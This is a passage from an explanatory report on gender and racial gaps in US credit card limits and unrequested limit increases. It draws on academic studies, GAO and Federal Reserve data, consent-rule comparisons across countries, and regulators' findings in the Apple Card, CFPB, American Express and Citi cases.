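Blascak and Tranfaglia also looked at card offers mailed between 2009 and 2017, because issuers rather than customers decide who receives them. Women received an average of 2.09 offers and men 2.36. Among mortgage holders with similar incomes, scores and other characteristics, women received offers at 80% to 90% of men's rate, depending on income.

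The advertised limits averaged $4,447 for women and $4,969 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the median was $1,500 for both. Among people with a mortgage, advertised limits were higher for women than for men. Issuers seem to have marketed cards to women less often, but they did not advertise lower limits to women like those in the main sample. However, applicants may have received limits quite different from those advertised.

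A gap in limits could also develop after customers open their accounts. In *A Note on Gender Differences in Credit Card Limit Changes*, Blascak and Tranfaglia (2024) studied 5.9 million limit changes that occurred while the person's number of cards stayed the same. Women and men had almost the same number of increases and cuts. The average increase was $2,155 for men and $1,932 for women, and the average cut was $4,103 for men and $3,859 for women. As percentages of the existing total limit, the changes were about the same for both. This was also true in the 2008–09 recession, when cuts were unusually common.

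They conclude that differences in the first limit matter more than later changes. This seems right for the relative gap, although they infer it by elimination because their data do not include the first limits. A low-and-grow strategy that raises everyone's limit by the same percentage would preserve the relative gap but widen the gap in dollars. If a man starts with $10,000 and a woman with $9,000, a 30% increase for both gives them $13,000 and $11,700, and the gap grows from $1,000 to $1,300.

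Income also seems to count most when an issuer sets the first limit. Blascak and Tranfaglia cite work by Fulford and Stavins, who found that the income people report when they apply affects their first limit but not later adjustments. An issuer that wants to find the source of a gap in limits should probably begin with how it uses reported income.

### How much automation can rule out

Blascak and Tranfaglia consider it "both infeasible and highly unlikely" that issuers deliberately give women lower limits. Issuers generally don't record an applicant's sex, regulators watch them closely, and software makes most of the decisions. These are good reasons to doubt that prejudice among staff is widespread.

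A rule can produce unequal limits even if no employee is prejudiced. Suppose software gives everyone with a certain credit score a limit equal to 10% of their stated income. A man who earns $60,000 gets a limit of $6,000, and a woman who earns $50,000 gets $5,000. If income predicts how much people can repay equally well for men and women, the difference reflects their finances. If women on $50,000 can repay as much as men on $60,000, perhaps because their incomes are steadier, the rule gives women too little, and removing staff from the process does not correct this.

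Blascak and Tranfaglia suggest that an algorithm might treat income, occupation or time in a job as a sign of future earnings, and that these signs may predict those earnings differently for women and men.

They also write that automation is "likely responsible" for a narrowing of the gap over time. Their figures support this only in part. The average raw gap grew from about $1,800 in 2006 to more than $2,300 at the end of 2017, and the change in women's favor occurred in the lower 60% of the distribution. Statistical scoring was already decades old in 2006, so the data include no period before automation for comparison. The data also end before 2018, so they mostly describe scorecards and expert rules and cannot show how learned policies treat women.

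To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of applicants' own choices, an analyst needs the issuer's records of who applied, what they reported and what they received. New York's financial regulator obtained these records for the Apple Card.

### Limits by neighborhood

The best-known figures on credit limits by race come from *Credit Cards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. GAO examined more than 650,000 general purpose card accounts at large banks from June 2013 to December 2021. The bank data do not include race, so GAO used the racial makeup of each cardholder's zip code. It compared typical neighborhoods of several kinds with zip codes where 86% of residents are white.

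| Zip code | Limit, raw gap | Limit, adjusted gap | Interest rate, raw gap | Interest rate, adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority Black | −$3,412 | −$710 | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Majority Hispanic | −$4,285 | −$1,477 | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Mixed, majority white | −$1,330 | −$540 | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |
| Mixed, no majority | −$1,079 | −$1,489 | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |

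The raw gaps control only for state and month. They are large relative to the median limit in mostly white zip codes, which was $8,100 in December 2019. The adjusted gaps also control for the cardholder's credit score, the range of incomes in the zip code, and whether the cardholder carried a balance, paid in full or did not use the card. These adjustments remove 79% of the gap in limits for majority-Black zip codes and 66% for majority-Hispanic ones. Credit scores and local incomes both account for much of the gap.

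Adjustment can also reveal a gap that is not visible in the raw figures. Limits in zip codes with more Asian residents were higher before adjustment but lower after it, and the adjusted gap was larger than for any other group. People in these areas had more credit than average, but less than GAO's model would predict from their high credit scores and their neighbors' high incomes. Issuers may have been less generous to them, or the cardholders may have earned less than their neighbors. GAO could not tell which because it had no up-to-date incomes for individuals.

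Zip code averages probably blur the differences between individuals. Only 58% of residents in GAO's typical majority-Black zip code are Black, so its average includes many people of other races. GAO also had data on separate accounts and could not add up each person's limits, as Blascak and Tranfaglia did, so someone with three small limits counted as three accounts. GAO did not design the study to detect illegal discrimination, and it names other possible causes, such as how much people compare offers and how many lenders compete for them.

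Cardholders in majority-Black zip codes who carried a balance owed $953 less than those in mostly white ones, but they tended to owe it for longer. In GAO's simulations, about 15% of their spells of debt ended in serious delinquency, compared with 7% in mostly white zip codes. This difference in risk could explain part of the raw gap in limits. The difference in risk could also be partly a result of worse terms, since a higher interest rate makes a debt harder to pay off.

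### What equal credit scores leave out

Adjusting for credit scores compares people of equal risk only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using credit records linked to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million people. The data include each person's reported race rather than a guess based on their address.

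Their first test, for calibration, compared people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650. Over the next four years, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. By this measure, scores understate the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The second test compared the earlier scores of people who had no such delinquency in the four years after they were scored. Black people's scores had been 71 points lower than white people's on average, so by this measure, scores are unfair to Black borrowers who pay. The difference was 13 points even among people with no late payment at all between 1997 and 2020.

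In GAO's model, each extra point of credit score is associated with a limit about $46 higher on an account. At that rate, a score 71 points lower would reduce a reliable borrower's limit on one card by about $3,300, and a score 13 points lower would reduce it by about $600. These estimates are rough, and the two studies may not have used the same kind of score.

As with approvals, no score can pass both tests when groups repay at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Adding points to every Black borrower's score would help those who repay but make the score an even less accurate measure of the group's risk. Bakker and colleagues argue that the only complete remedy is to close the gap in repayment. Better information about individuals could still reduce both problems.

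The calibration result also means that GAO's adjusted gaps cannot show on their own whether limits are fair. An issuer with better information than the credit score, such as customers' account history at the same bank, could correctly predict more defaults among Black customers with a score of 650 than among white customers with the same score. It could then set lower average limits for the Black customers without considering race. The remaining $710 gap could come from such predictions, from unfair treatment, or from both. Even an adjusted gap of zero would not prove fairness, because many people who repay had scores that were too low to begin with.

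Using zip codes to represent race can hide this kind of miscalibration. VantageScore, a credit scoring company, used them this way in an earlier study and found no racial bias in its score. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in a revision of the same paper, reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the use of zip codes. The same problem could also affect Albanesi and Vamossy's finding that a new model helped people in mostly minority zip codes.

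### How early the gaps appear

According to the revision, the average credit score of Black Americans was already 95 points below that of white Americans at age 25, and it was 92 points below at age 60. In 2020, the average scores across all ages were 621 for Black people, 670 for Hispanic people, 719 for white people and 746 for Asian people.

In the whole population, Black and white people's credit records differ mainly in missed payments, so thin files do not seem to be the main reason. By age 30, Black people were about as likely as others to have a credit file, and they had 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for white people. Blattner and Nelson found a much larger difference in the number of accounts, but only among mortgage applicants. By the same age, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had a delinquency of at least 90 days on their record. The most common source was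 unpaid phone, television and utility bills that had gone to debt collectors, and far fewer delinquencies came from credit cards or loans. A young person can therefore start with a low card limit, or no card, because of an old phone bill.

Income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in missed payments between groups. Where people grew up explains some of the rest. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families moved at different ages and found that each additional year in a county where people tend to pay their debts made a child more likely to do so as an adult, even with the same adult income. They have less evidence about why this happens. A card issuer cannot change any of this, but its model will carry these childhood differences into people's credit limits.

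There is also some evidence that card issuers add little racial inequality of their own. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Butler, Mayer and Weston that found racial gaps in approval and interest rates for car loans but none in card lending to the same borrowers. This supports the view that automated decisions leave less room for staff prejudice, but the study did not test whether the credit scores used in those decisions are fair.

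### Refusals and partial approvals

Studies of credit limits leave out people who have no card. In 2025, 87% of white adults in the US had one, compared with 68% of Black adults, 72% of Hispanic adults and 90% of Asian adults, according to the Federal Reserve's *Credit* (2026), part of its annual report on household finances. Even if every cardholder had one card with a limit of $8,100, the average limit would be about $7,000 for white adults and $5,500 for Black adults, counting those without a card as having a limit of zero.

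In the same survey, people who applied for credit in the past year report whether a lender refused them or approved less than they wanted. Their answers cover all kinds of credit, including loans.

| Refused or approved for less | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26% | 53% | 48% |
| 2021 | 22% | 46% | 37% |
| 2025 | 25% | 54% | 46% |

The yearly figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)*. The gaps shrank during the pandemic and then returned to about their earlier size. This measure showed no lasting improvement over ten years in which algorithms became more widely used, though other changes in the economy could have masked a benefit from them. Differences remained after the Federal Reserve adjusted for characteristics such as income and age. The Federal Reserve does not mention credit scores in its published adjustment, so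 the remaining gap is weak evidence of whether lenders treated equal risks equally.

The question also groups applicants who asked for a $10,000 limit and got $8,000 with those who got nothing. People's reports can also differ greatly from lenders' records. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey put the rejection rate for card applicants at 12.9%, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Applications Hit 3-Year Peak as Banks Slash Rejection Rates*, while large issuers approved only 41% of applications in 2024. One likely reason is that people with poor credit apply several times, and each refusal counts separately in the issuers' figures.

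Comparable data on card limits from other countries are scarce, and the nearest evidence on women and men concerns business loans. *Gender Bias in SME Lending* (2020), a study of Turkish lending, summarizes two earlier findings. In Italy, women paid higher interest rates even when they had better credit histories. At a Brazilian microfinance lender with 34,000 applications, women were no more likely than men to be turned down, but they received smaller loans, and the difference grew with the size of the project. Similarly, women's and men's card limits in the US differ mainly at the top. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2021 UK study that found lending bias against immigrants and older people.

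## Limit increases that banks grant without being asked

Credit bureau records show when a person's limit went up, but not whether the person had asked for the increase. Large US banks report that information to the Federal Reserve every month for each account. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) uses the reports of 26 banks from 2014 to 2024, which cover more than 70% of the US card market.

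*More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) reports that about 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, which adds roughly $160 billion of credit, and that banks initiate about 80% of these increases. Limit increases provide about a third of new credit on cards, and newly opened cards provide the rest. In a typical quarter, about 4% of cards get an increase and 0.5% get a cut.

The study can show which ways of using a card tend to precede a higher limit. It does not measure race or sex, so it cannot show whether women or Black cardholders get fewer increases than others. Each record also covers a single account, so the researchers cannot calculate a person's total credit.

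### Low-and-grow in practice

Banks use low-and-grow, which means starting with a low limit and raising it over time, mainly for risky customers. A card opened by someone with a credit score below 600 starts with an average limit of $700, which rises to almost $5,000 after eight years. For someone with a score above 760, the average rises from $12,000 to about $15,000 over the same period.

These averages exaggerate what a typical risky customer gains, because many accounts drop out when customers close them or banks write off the debt. Among cards that lasted until the end of 2024, the average limit rose about 75% in five years, from $1,300 to $2,300. Including the closed and written-off accounts in the starting average makes the rise 285%. Customers whose credit scores stayed low reached an average of only $1,600 after five years, so much of the growth went to people whose scores improved.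 Linking increases to scores makes sense for managing risk, but it probably does less for someone who handles the card well while an old phone bill keeps their score down.

When a customer opens a card, the bank has only a credit report, a score and the income the applicant stated. A few months later, it also knows how the customer spends and pays. Almost a third of the increases on cards opened with low scores come in the first six months. Banks also learn from each other. Bord and colleagues cite research by Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones, who found that lenders raise the limit on an existing card after the customer opens a new one, apparently because they see the new card as a good sign. For someone with little credit history, approval for one card can therefore also lead to a higher limit on another.

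The next table compares all active cards with those that were about to get an increase.

| | All cards | Unrequested increase | Requested increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score above 760 | 44% | 25% | 29% |
| Credit score 680–760 | 23% | 33% | 33% |
| Credit score 620–680 | 25% | 37% | 32% |
| Lowest credit scores | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Income under $40,000 | 24% | 32% | 25% |
| Income over $150,000 | 9% | 8% | 13% |
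| Carried a balance | 44% | 60% | 45% |
| Average limit beforehand | $9,900 | $7,600 | $8,100 |
| Average increase | – | $2,500 | $3,000 |

People with incomes under $40,000 hold 24% of the cards but get 32% of the unrequested increases. Among cards with similar scores, balances and other characteristics, income barely affects the chance of an unrequested increase. This fits Blascak and Tranfaglia's finding that women and men get about the same number of increases despite their unequal incomes. Requested increases go more often to people with high incomes. If banks could raise limits only on request, more of the new credit would probably go to better-off people, unless others started asking more often.

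### What the banks' choices reveal

Outsiders can't see the banks' algorithms, so Bord and colleagues infer how they work from the banks' decisions, an approach economists call revealed preference. The researchers split utilization into debt from earlier months, on which the customer pays interest, and new purchases. They estimate how each part relates to the chance of an unrequested increase in the following month, holding constant the credit score, income, current limit, interest rate, state, lender, type of card and other factors.

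Customers are most likely to get an increase when their revolving debt is between 30% and 70% of their limit. Those above 90% are no more likely to get one than those with no revolving debt. A profit formula like Rappi's would produce this pattern, because interest makes an increase worthwhile until the risk of default outweighs it.

Banks grant unrequested increases to almost 4% of revolvers each quarter and to 2% of transactors. Requested increases are equally common in the two groups. This is good evidence that the difference in unrequested increases comes from the banks' choices and not from revolvers wanting more credit.

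In slides for a talk on the paper, Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026) equate moderate revolving debt with a 70-point increase in credit score. Other versions give 60 or 66 points. The increase is measured over the past three months, and few scores rise that much so quickly. The comparison shows that revolving debt matters a great deal, but it doesn't mean that a revolver with a score of 650 gets the same treatment as a transactor with a score of 720.

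Banks seem to want customers who use their cards heavily, whether or not they pay interest. In the slides, ten extra percentage points of utilization from purchases are associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the monthly chance of a limit increase, which averages 1.2%. Ten extra points from revolving debt are associated with a rise of only about 0.1. These estimates assume a linear relationship, which fits revolving debt poorly because the chance of an increase rises and then falls as that debt grows. However, the more detailed estimates also show a larger effect for purchases.

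Among customers with the lowest credit scores, banks are more likely to raise the limits of those who pay in full and carry no revolving debt. These customers have a 2.1% chance of an unrequested increase each month, about twice the 1.0% average for everyone in that score group. Banks therefore favor customers who carry revolving debt mainly when their scores are middling or good.

Bord and colleagues also looked for a link between limit increases and machine learning. They counted how often each lender used the terms "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its 2024 annual filing, and split the lenders at the median. They then measured how much revolving debt exceeded each card's original limit. If a card opened with a $700 limit now carries $1,500, for example, $800 of the debt depends on later increases. Debt above the original limit makes up 60% of revolving balances on cards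 opened with the lowest credit scores and 12% on those opened with the highest. In every score group, the share was larger at lenders that used the two terms more often. These lenders did not set systematically lower first limits, so low starting limits do not explain the difference.

This is only a correlation, and the measure is crude. A bank may mention machine learning because it uses the technology to detect fraud, or because investors like to hear about it. The filings date from 2024, while the debt depends on increases granted over ten years. With so few lenders, one or two large issuers that have long relied on low-and-grow could produce the whole pattern. Comparing the same bank's increases before and after it adopted a learned policy would provide better evidence.

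### What customers do with the credit

Utilization drops as soon as a bank raises a limit, but Bord and colleagues found that revolving utilization returns to its old level within six to eight months. For example, a customer who owes $2,100 on a $7,500 limit has a utilization of 28%. If the limit rises to $10,500 and utilization returns to 28%, the customer owes $2,940. The additional $840 is 28% of the limit increase. The researchers found that debt rises by about 30% of the increase, and the pattern is similar for people who were well below their old limit.

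Some of that borrowing might have happened anyway, if banks choose customers who are about to borrow more. Randomized trials avoid this problem.

*Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydin, 2022) reports that borrowing per extra dollar of limit in the Turkish trial grew from 11 cents in the first quarter to 28 cents by the third year. The bank's automatic rule had already picked 45,307 customers for an increase, according to Aydin's registration of the trial (2015). The bank delayed the increase by nine months for 12,683 of them, chosen at random. The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of monthly income. Because the delay lasted only nine months, the third-year estimate relies more on differences in when customers got their increases.

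The trial measures the effect of higher limits only on customers whose limits the bank wanted to raise. The bank first considered the expected effect on revenue and default, then removed customers with risky scores or past delinquencies, according to Aydin's appendix. The excluded customers might have borrowed more or defaulted more often.

In *Learning in the Limit*, Yin (2024) ran a similar trial with 17,000 customers of a large Chinese bank. Over six months, customers who received the usual notice of an increase spent 0.37 yuan more and took on 0.15 yuan more debt for each extra yuan of limit. Another group got the same increase but were also told that the bank had picked them at random from customers with good credit. Their spending rose 37% less. In a survey, customers who received the usual notice expected to earn more in their current jobs, though they did not plan to work longer hours.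 Those told about the random selection did not expect to earn more.

An unrequested limit increase doesn't necessarily mean that a customer's income will rise, though some customers treat it as good news about their future. Yin's theoretical model allows for a bank that raises limits when it expects a customer's income to fall, because people who are short of money borrow more and pay more interest. A customer who spends more after such an increase, expecting a pay raise, would be mistaken.

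*Precautionary Debt Capacity* (Aydin and Kim, 2024) found a stronger response in a trial with small firms. For every dollar added to their credit lines, the firms drew 35 cents in the short run and 55 cents in the long run, with no measurable effect on late payments. But they gradually invested the money, so the late-payment result offers little reassurance about households that borrow to consume.

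### Whether the extra debt is a problem

When someone's hours have been cut and their card is at its limit, more credit can help them pay for groceries or a car repair and spread the cost over several months. *Expanding Credit Access*, which randomly assigned consumer loans with an interest rate of 200% a year, found significant net benefits for borrowers even at that rate. But people normally apply for a loan because they have a use for it, while an unrequested increase also reaches people who had no plan to borrow.

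In all the household studies above, even people well below their limits respond to an increase, so it is less clear that a higher limit relieves a shortage of credit. Aydin suggests that these people keep unused credit as a reserve. Someone who owes $1,000 on a $5,000 limit has $4,000 left for emergencies. If the limit rises to $8,000, they can owe $2,000 and still have $6,000 left. Such borrowing may be sensible. Yin adds that people may borrow because they expect a higher income, which could be mistaken but is not a lack of self-control.

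Bord and colleagues emphasize self-control, citing studies in which people with self-control problems were more likely to have card debt and often failed to follow their own plans for paying it off. They cannot distinguish this explanation from the others using their data on limits, so their conclusions about welfare depend on a model.

The model follows simulated households from age 25 to 80 as they work, lose jobs, save, borrow on a card and sometimes default. Everyone starts with the lowest limit, and increases follow the pattern in the bank data. "Standard" households care only about what they consume. "Tempted" households also suffer from the effort of not spending everything they could:

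satisfaction = value of actual spending − 0.28 × (value of the most they could spend now − value of actual spending)

Suppose a household's actual spending is worth 10 to it, and spending all its money and available credit would be worth 15. Its satisfaction is 10 − 0.28 × 5 = 8.6. If a higher limit raises the 15 to 18, satisfaction falls to about 7.8, even if the household doesn't borrow another dollar. Tempted households also tend to spend sooner, since money they save will only tempt them later, so a higher limit can lead them to borrow more than is good for them.

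The researchers chose the share of tempted households, which they did not observe, along with several other values so that the simulated economy resembled the real one in how many people had card debt, how much they owed, how much of their limits they used and how often they defaulted. The best match had 40% tempted households, within the range of 25% to 60% that other studies report for people who put too much weight on the present. In the model, 76% of tempted households carry card debt, compared with 19% of standard ones. Limit increases nearly always help customers with little or no debt on the card, but most increases for those using more than half their limit make them worse off.

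### Banning increases or asking first

Countries differ widely in what they allow. The following rules are as Bord and colleagues describe them.

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| United States | Banks may raise a limit without asking, if the customer can afford the payments |
| United Kingdom | No increase for customers in persistent debt for 12 months or more |
| Canada | The customer must agree to each increase |
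| Australia | Banks may not start or suggest an increase, but customers may request one |
| European Union | Member states had until November 20, 2026 to require the customer's approval or request |

In the US, the affordability rule rarely stops an increase, according to research by Fulford and Stavins that Bord and colleagues cite. The British restriction came out of an agreement between card companies and their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and applies even if the customer asks for the increase. In Britain, customers are in persistent debt if they have paid more in interest and fees than toward the debt itself. Singapore and New Zealand have consent rules similar to Canada's.

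Bord and colleagues simulated a ban on credit limit increases for cardholders who carry a balance, and a rule requiring banks to get a cardholder's consent before raising a limit. They measured the benefit of each policy as the percentage change in consumption that would make households as well off without the policy as with it.

| | Everyone | Standard | Tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for revolvers | +1.12% | −0.21% | +3.12% |
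| Ban, lender adjusts | +0.21% | −0.24% | +0.89% |
| Consent | +1.16% | −0.19% | +3.19% |
| Consent, lender adjusts | +0.27% | −0.20% | +0.98% |

Under either policy, the 60% of households without self-control problems lose a little and the other 40% gain a lot. The slides give slightly revised figures for the ban, with a gain of 1.15% overall and a loss of 0.13% for standard households. Most of the gain remains if one ignores the discomfort of temptation and counts only its effect on spending and debt.

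The gains are much smaller when the simulated lender chooses a new, more profitable rule for increases. This is partly because this lender grants fewer increases even without regulation, so there are fewer harmful ones to prevent. Real banks grant more increases than this lender would, which makes the larger estimates more plausible in one respect. But those estimates rest on the implausible assumption that banks don't respond to the new rules. The model sets card interest at 14% a year, about half the rate on new US accounts in 2024, so it may understate what the extra debt costs.

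Kovacs argues in King's College London's *New research finds banks' algorithms are driving Americans deeper into debt* that modest regulation could help many households "while only slightly restricting access to credit". That seems to understate the restriction in the model, where the ban reduces the yearly chance of an increase from about 5.5% to 1.0%, and requiring consent reduces it to 1.9%. The simulated ban is also stricter than the British rule, because it applies to anyone with revolving debt in a given year, however briefly they have carried it.

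A consent rule works only if people refuse increases that would harm them. In the main simulation, tempted households know they have a self-control problem and refuse. If none of them knew, the benefit of consent would disappear, while the ban would work about as well as before. Studies suggest that between 50% and 80% of people with self-control problems underestimate them. In the version where the lender doesn't adjust, that would reduce the gain from consent to between 0.2% and 0.6%.

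Canada's 2010 rule requiring banks to get consent before raising a customer's credit limit allows a partial test of such rules. In April 2011, Canada clarified that a single agreement to all future increases was not enough. The regulator later found that one large bank had not obtained proper consent. *Adverse Selection and Learning in Consumer Credit Markets* (Cui and Smith, 2026) compares this bank's customers with those of banks that had complied, using credit records for 24 million people from 2009 to 2017.

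One argument against requiring customers' consent to a limit increase is that those who accept would be riskier on average. In an example with 1,000 customers, 20 will fail to repay. Without a consent rule, all 1,000 get an increase and 2% of them are bad risks. With the rule, all 20 still accept, so it doesn't protect them, but 200 of the others decline, which raises the share of bad risks among customers with higher limits to 2.5%.

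The data fit this idea. Over the two years after an increase, customers who had consented had 4.6% more in missed payments, or about $7 more per account each year, than those whose bank had not properly asked. The banks that complied made their increases about 19% smaller but granted them more often, by about two percentage points a year relative to the other bank. Overall, their customers got $54 less in new credit per account each year, a drop of about a tenth.

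This is far from the two-thirds drop in increases that Bord and colleagues' model predicts under a consent rule. The gap suggests that few Canadians use the rule to protect themselves from temptation. But the comparison depends heavily on one bank, which gave unusually many increases just before the 2011 clarification. The regulator's finding of non-compliance covered only February 2015 to March 2017, while Cui and Smith assume that the bank was out of compliance from 2011 on.

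Cui and Smith suggest that smaller increases became more frequent because banks learn from whether borrowers accept them. In their model, impatient borrowers are more likely to accept a modest offer, while patient ones may decline in the hope of a better one. The lender then offers a small second increase to those who accepted and a much larger one to those who declined. Final limits are lower on average for both kinds of borrower. Both are also worse off than without the consent rule, unless one counts the random likes and dislikes that the model adds to each decision.

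Cui and Smith's model cannot show that consent protects anyone from debt, because it assumes that every extra dollar of limit benefits the borrower. Bord and colleagues assume that extra credit tempts 40% of households. These different assumptions explain much of the disagreement about consent, and the Canadian data on missed payments cannot resolve it. A randomized trial could help if it followed customers for several years and recorded their card debt, savings, late payments and opinions of the increase.

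Neither model lets lenders change who gets a card. Low-and-grow depends on later increases, so a ban on unrequested increases could make accounts with $700 limits less profitable. Banks might then open fewer of them, in which case the ban would protect some people who already have cards but make it harder for people with thin credit files or low scores to get one. Bord and colleagues acknowledge that lenders might change their wider credit policies, and note that the effects of the new rules remain largely unstudied.

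## What regulators found inside card issuers, and what they still check

Bord and colleagues had to infer banks' rules from the limits customers received. A regulator can demand the rules themselves, applications and internal records, and can question staff. Regulators seldom publish what they find, and the fullest account concerns the Apple Card.

### A limit 20 times higher

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs wrote the credit policy and made the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they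 could get an increase. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his and his wife's limits. Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'.

Goldman Sachs's card-issuing bank had a New York charter, so the New York State Department of Financial Services could examine it. The Department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the launch and the first complaints. Its analysts used regression and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The Department also found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank judged them by a different standard. In March 2021 it reported finding no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether disparate treatment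 or disparate impact.

The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts, utilization and missed payments. Many couples believed that shared finances entitled them to equal limits, but their credit records typically differed. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Some people mainly use a partner's card as an authorized user, who can spend on the account without being its holder. Lenders may give this history less weight, so an authorized user can help run a household's finances for years and still have a thin credit file.

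The Department did not publish the entrepreneur's file or his wife's, so outsiders cannot check what produced the 20-fold gap between their credit limits. The bank's quick reversal shows that it was willing to lend these two women far more than it first offered, though the publicity may have helped. The reversal does not prove that the bank's model was biased.

The Department did find fault with how the bank treated its customers. The bank could give reasons when a regulator asked, but it had not given them to cardholders. It had rushed to meet internal deadlines and seemed unprepared for customers who would be surprised by their limits. The six-month wait made this worse, and the bank dropped it soon after the complaints. Apple later published a general list of the information used in its card decisions. In June 2020, the companies also started a program that gives some rejected applicants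 steps to follow, such as paying down debt, and offers them a card if they succeed. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

### The trial with Apple purchase data

In the months after the launch, Goldman Sachs also tried alternative data. It invited some applicants with little or no credit history, whom it would otherwise have refused, to share their Apple customer records, which included their purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods on file. Those who qualified got a limit of at most $2,500, about what large issuers gave new cardholders with credit scores between 620 and 659 in 2024.

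Regulators call this design a "second look". It carries little risk for applicants because the lender uses the extra data only on people it has already decided to refuse, so at worst they are still refused.

The bank ended the trial after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The Department gave no figures on how many people got a card this way or how many repaid, so the result is hard to generalize. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues found a similar result at Rappi, where information about app orders barely improved predictions of card balances. Phone purchases are also much weaker evidence of someone's ability to repay than the money moving through their bank account.

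### What equal credit records can hide

The Apple Card finding addresses the accusation that the bank treated women worse than men with the same records. An example shows why the Department's comparison could not also establish whether those records were a fair basis for setting limits.

Suppose an issuer gives a $10,000 limit to applicants with a mortgage on their credit record and $4,000 to everyone else.

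| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage on record, limit $10,000 | 60 | 30 |
| No mortgage on record, limit $4,000 | 40 | 70 |
| Average limit | $7,600 | $5,800 |
| Gap between people with the same record | $0 | $0 |

The women's average limit is $1,800 lower, but the gap disappears in a regression that controls for recorded mortgages. Suppose that 40 of the 70 women without a recorded mortgage help to pay one in a husband's name. They may be as reliable as the people with $10,000 limits, yet the issuer treats them like people who have never paid a mortgage. The regression cannot reveal this mistake, because the issuer treats men and women with the same record alike.

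Repayment data could show whether the model overestimates risk for women without a recorded mortgage. It does if they default less often than men without one at the same limit. An examiner could also check whether another model predicts default equally well while relying less on mortgages. The Department reported neither test. It also did not publish which characteristics it held equal or the size of any remaining difference. A result that holds on average across 400,000 people could conceal a problem in a small group, such as recently divorced women.

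The Department wrote that even lawful credit scoring can carry past discrimination forward, and it called for stronger laws. One of its examples is payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that people usually repay from their next wages. Payday lenders often don't report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit files, so defaulting can lower a borrower's score while repaying often won't raise it.

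### Examiners inside other card issuers

Federal examiners went further than New York had in their findings on scoring models at other card issuers. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a summary of recent examinations, Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants in both approval and pricing. Certain scoring models contributed to the gaps in several card products, particularly for Black applicants. The examiners' analysis suggested that the gaps came partly from how the issuers had built or used the models.

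To test this, the examiners built alternative models with openly available software for reducing such gaps. They kept each issuer's credit strategy, type of machine learning algorithm and outside settings the same, so that any improvement would not come from a looser lending policy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that seemed able to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

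Regulators also found that the issuers had not properly searched for less discriminatory alternatives themselves. They told the issuers to test their models for gaps and, where they found any, to write down which business need the model served. If that need was predicting default, for example, the issuer had to measure how much less accurate each alternative would be and record why it chose its model. The issuers had begun to comply by January 2025.

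These findings are consistent with the Apple Card investigation, in which New York examined whether the bank treated people with equal records equally. The CFPB examined whether using the same records differently would produce smaller gaps. An issuer can pass New York's test and fail the CFPB's, as the one in the mortgage example probably would.

The evidence is hard to weigh, however, because the CFPB named no issuer and gave no numbers. It did not define "comparable" accuracy, and it referred to companies in the plural even where a finding might concern only one. Its examiners looked at applications and pricing, so the findings do not cover credit limits or later limit increases. Still, this is the most direct official evidence that models used for credit cards were adding to racial gaps, and that the issuers could have avoided some of that effect.

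The same examinations covered car lenders, and some of their models had more than a thousand inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy without measuring how much it added, even when they knew it was closely related to a protected trait. A card issuer with detailed records of its customers' purchases could easily make the same mistake.

### When rules or staff were at fault

In other card cases, people's decisions caused the problem. In 2017 the CFPB found that American Express had given more than 200,000 customers in Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and other US territories worse terms than customers in the 50 states. Over about ten years, the company had charged them higher interest rates, applied stricter credit cutoffs and forgiven less of their debt. American Express had reported the problem itself and already paid about $95 million in compensation. The CFPB ordered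 it to pay at least another $1 million and imposed no penalty.

Comparing people with equal credit records works well here. A customer in San Juan should have received the same offer as one in Miami with the same score, income and debts, but did not. An issuer that tests each region's rules separately would never make that comparison.

The Citi case involved deliberate discrimination by staff. According to the CFPB's order of November 2023, employees who handled store card applications from 2015 to 2021 singled out people whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", especially around Glendale, California, which has a large Armenian American community. The employees associated these names with fraud, and they refused some applicants and put others through extra checks. Supervisors warned staff not to discuss the practice in writing, and employees hid it from applicants by giving false reasons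 for refusals. Citi agreed to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in compensation. Software without access to surnames could not have directly singled out applicants by surname.

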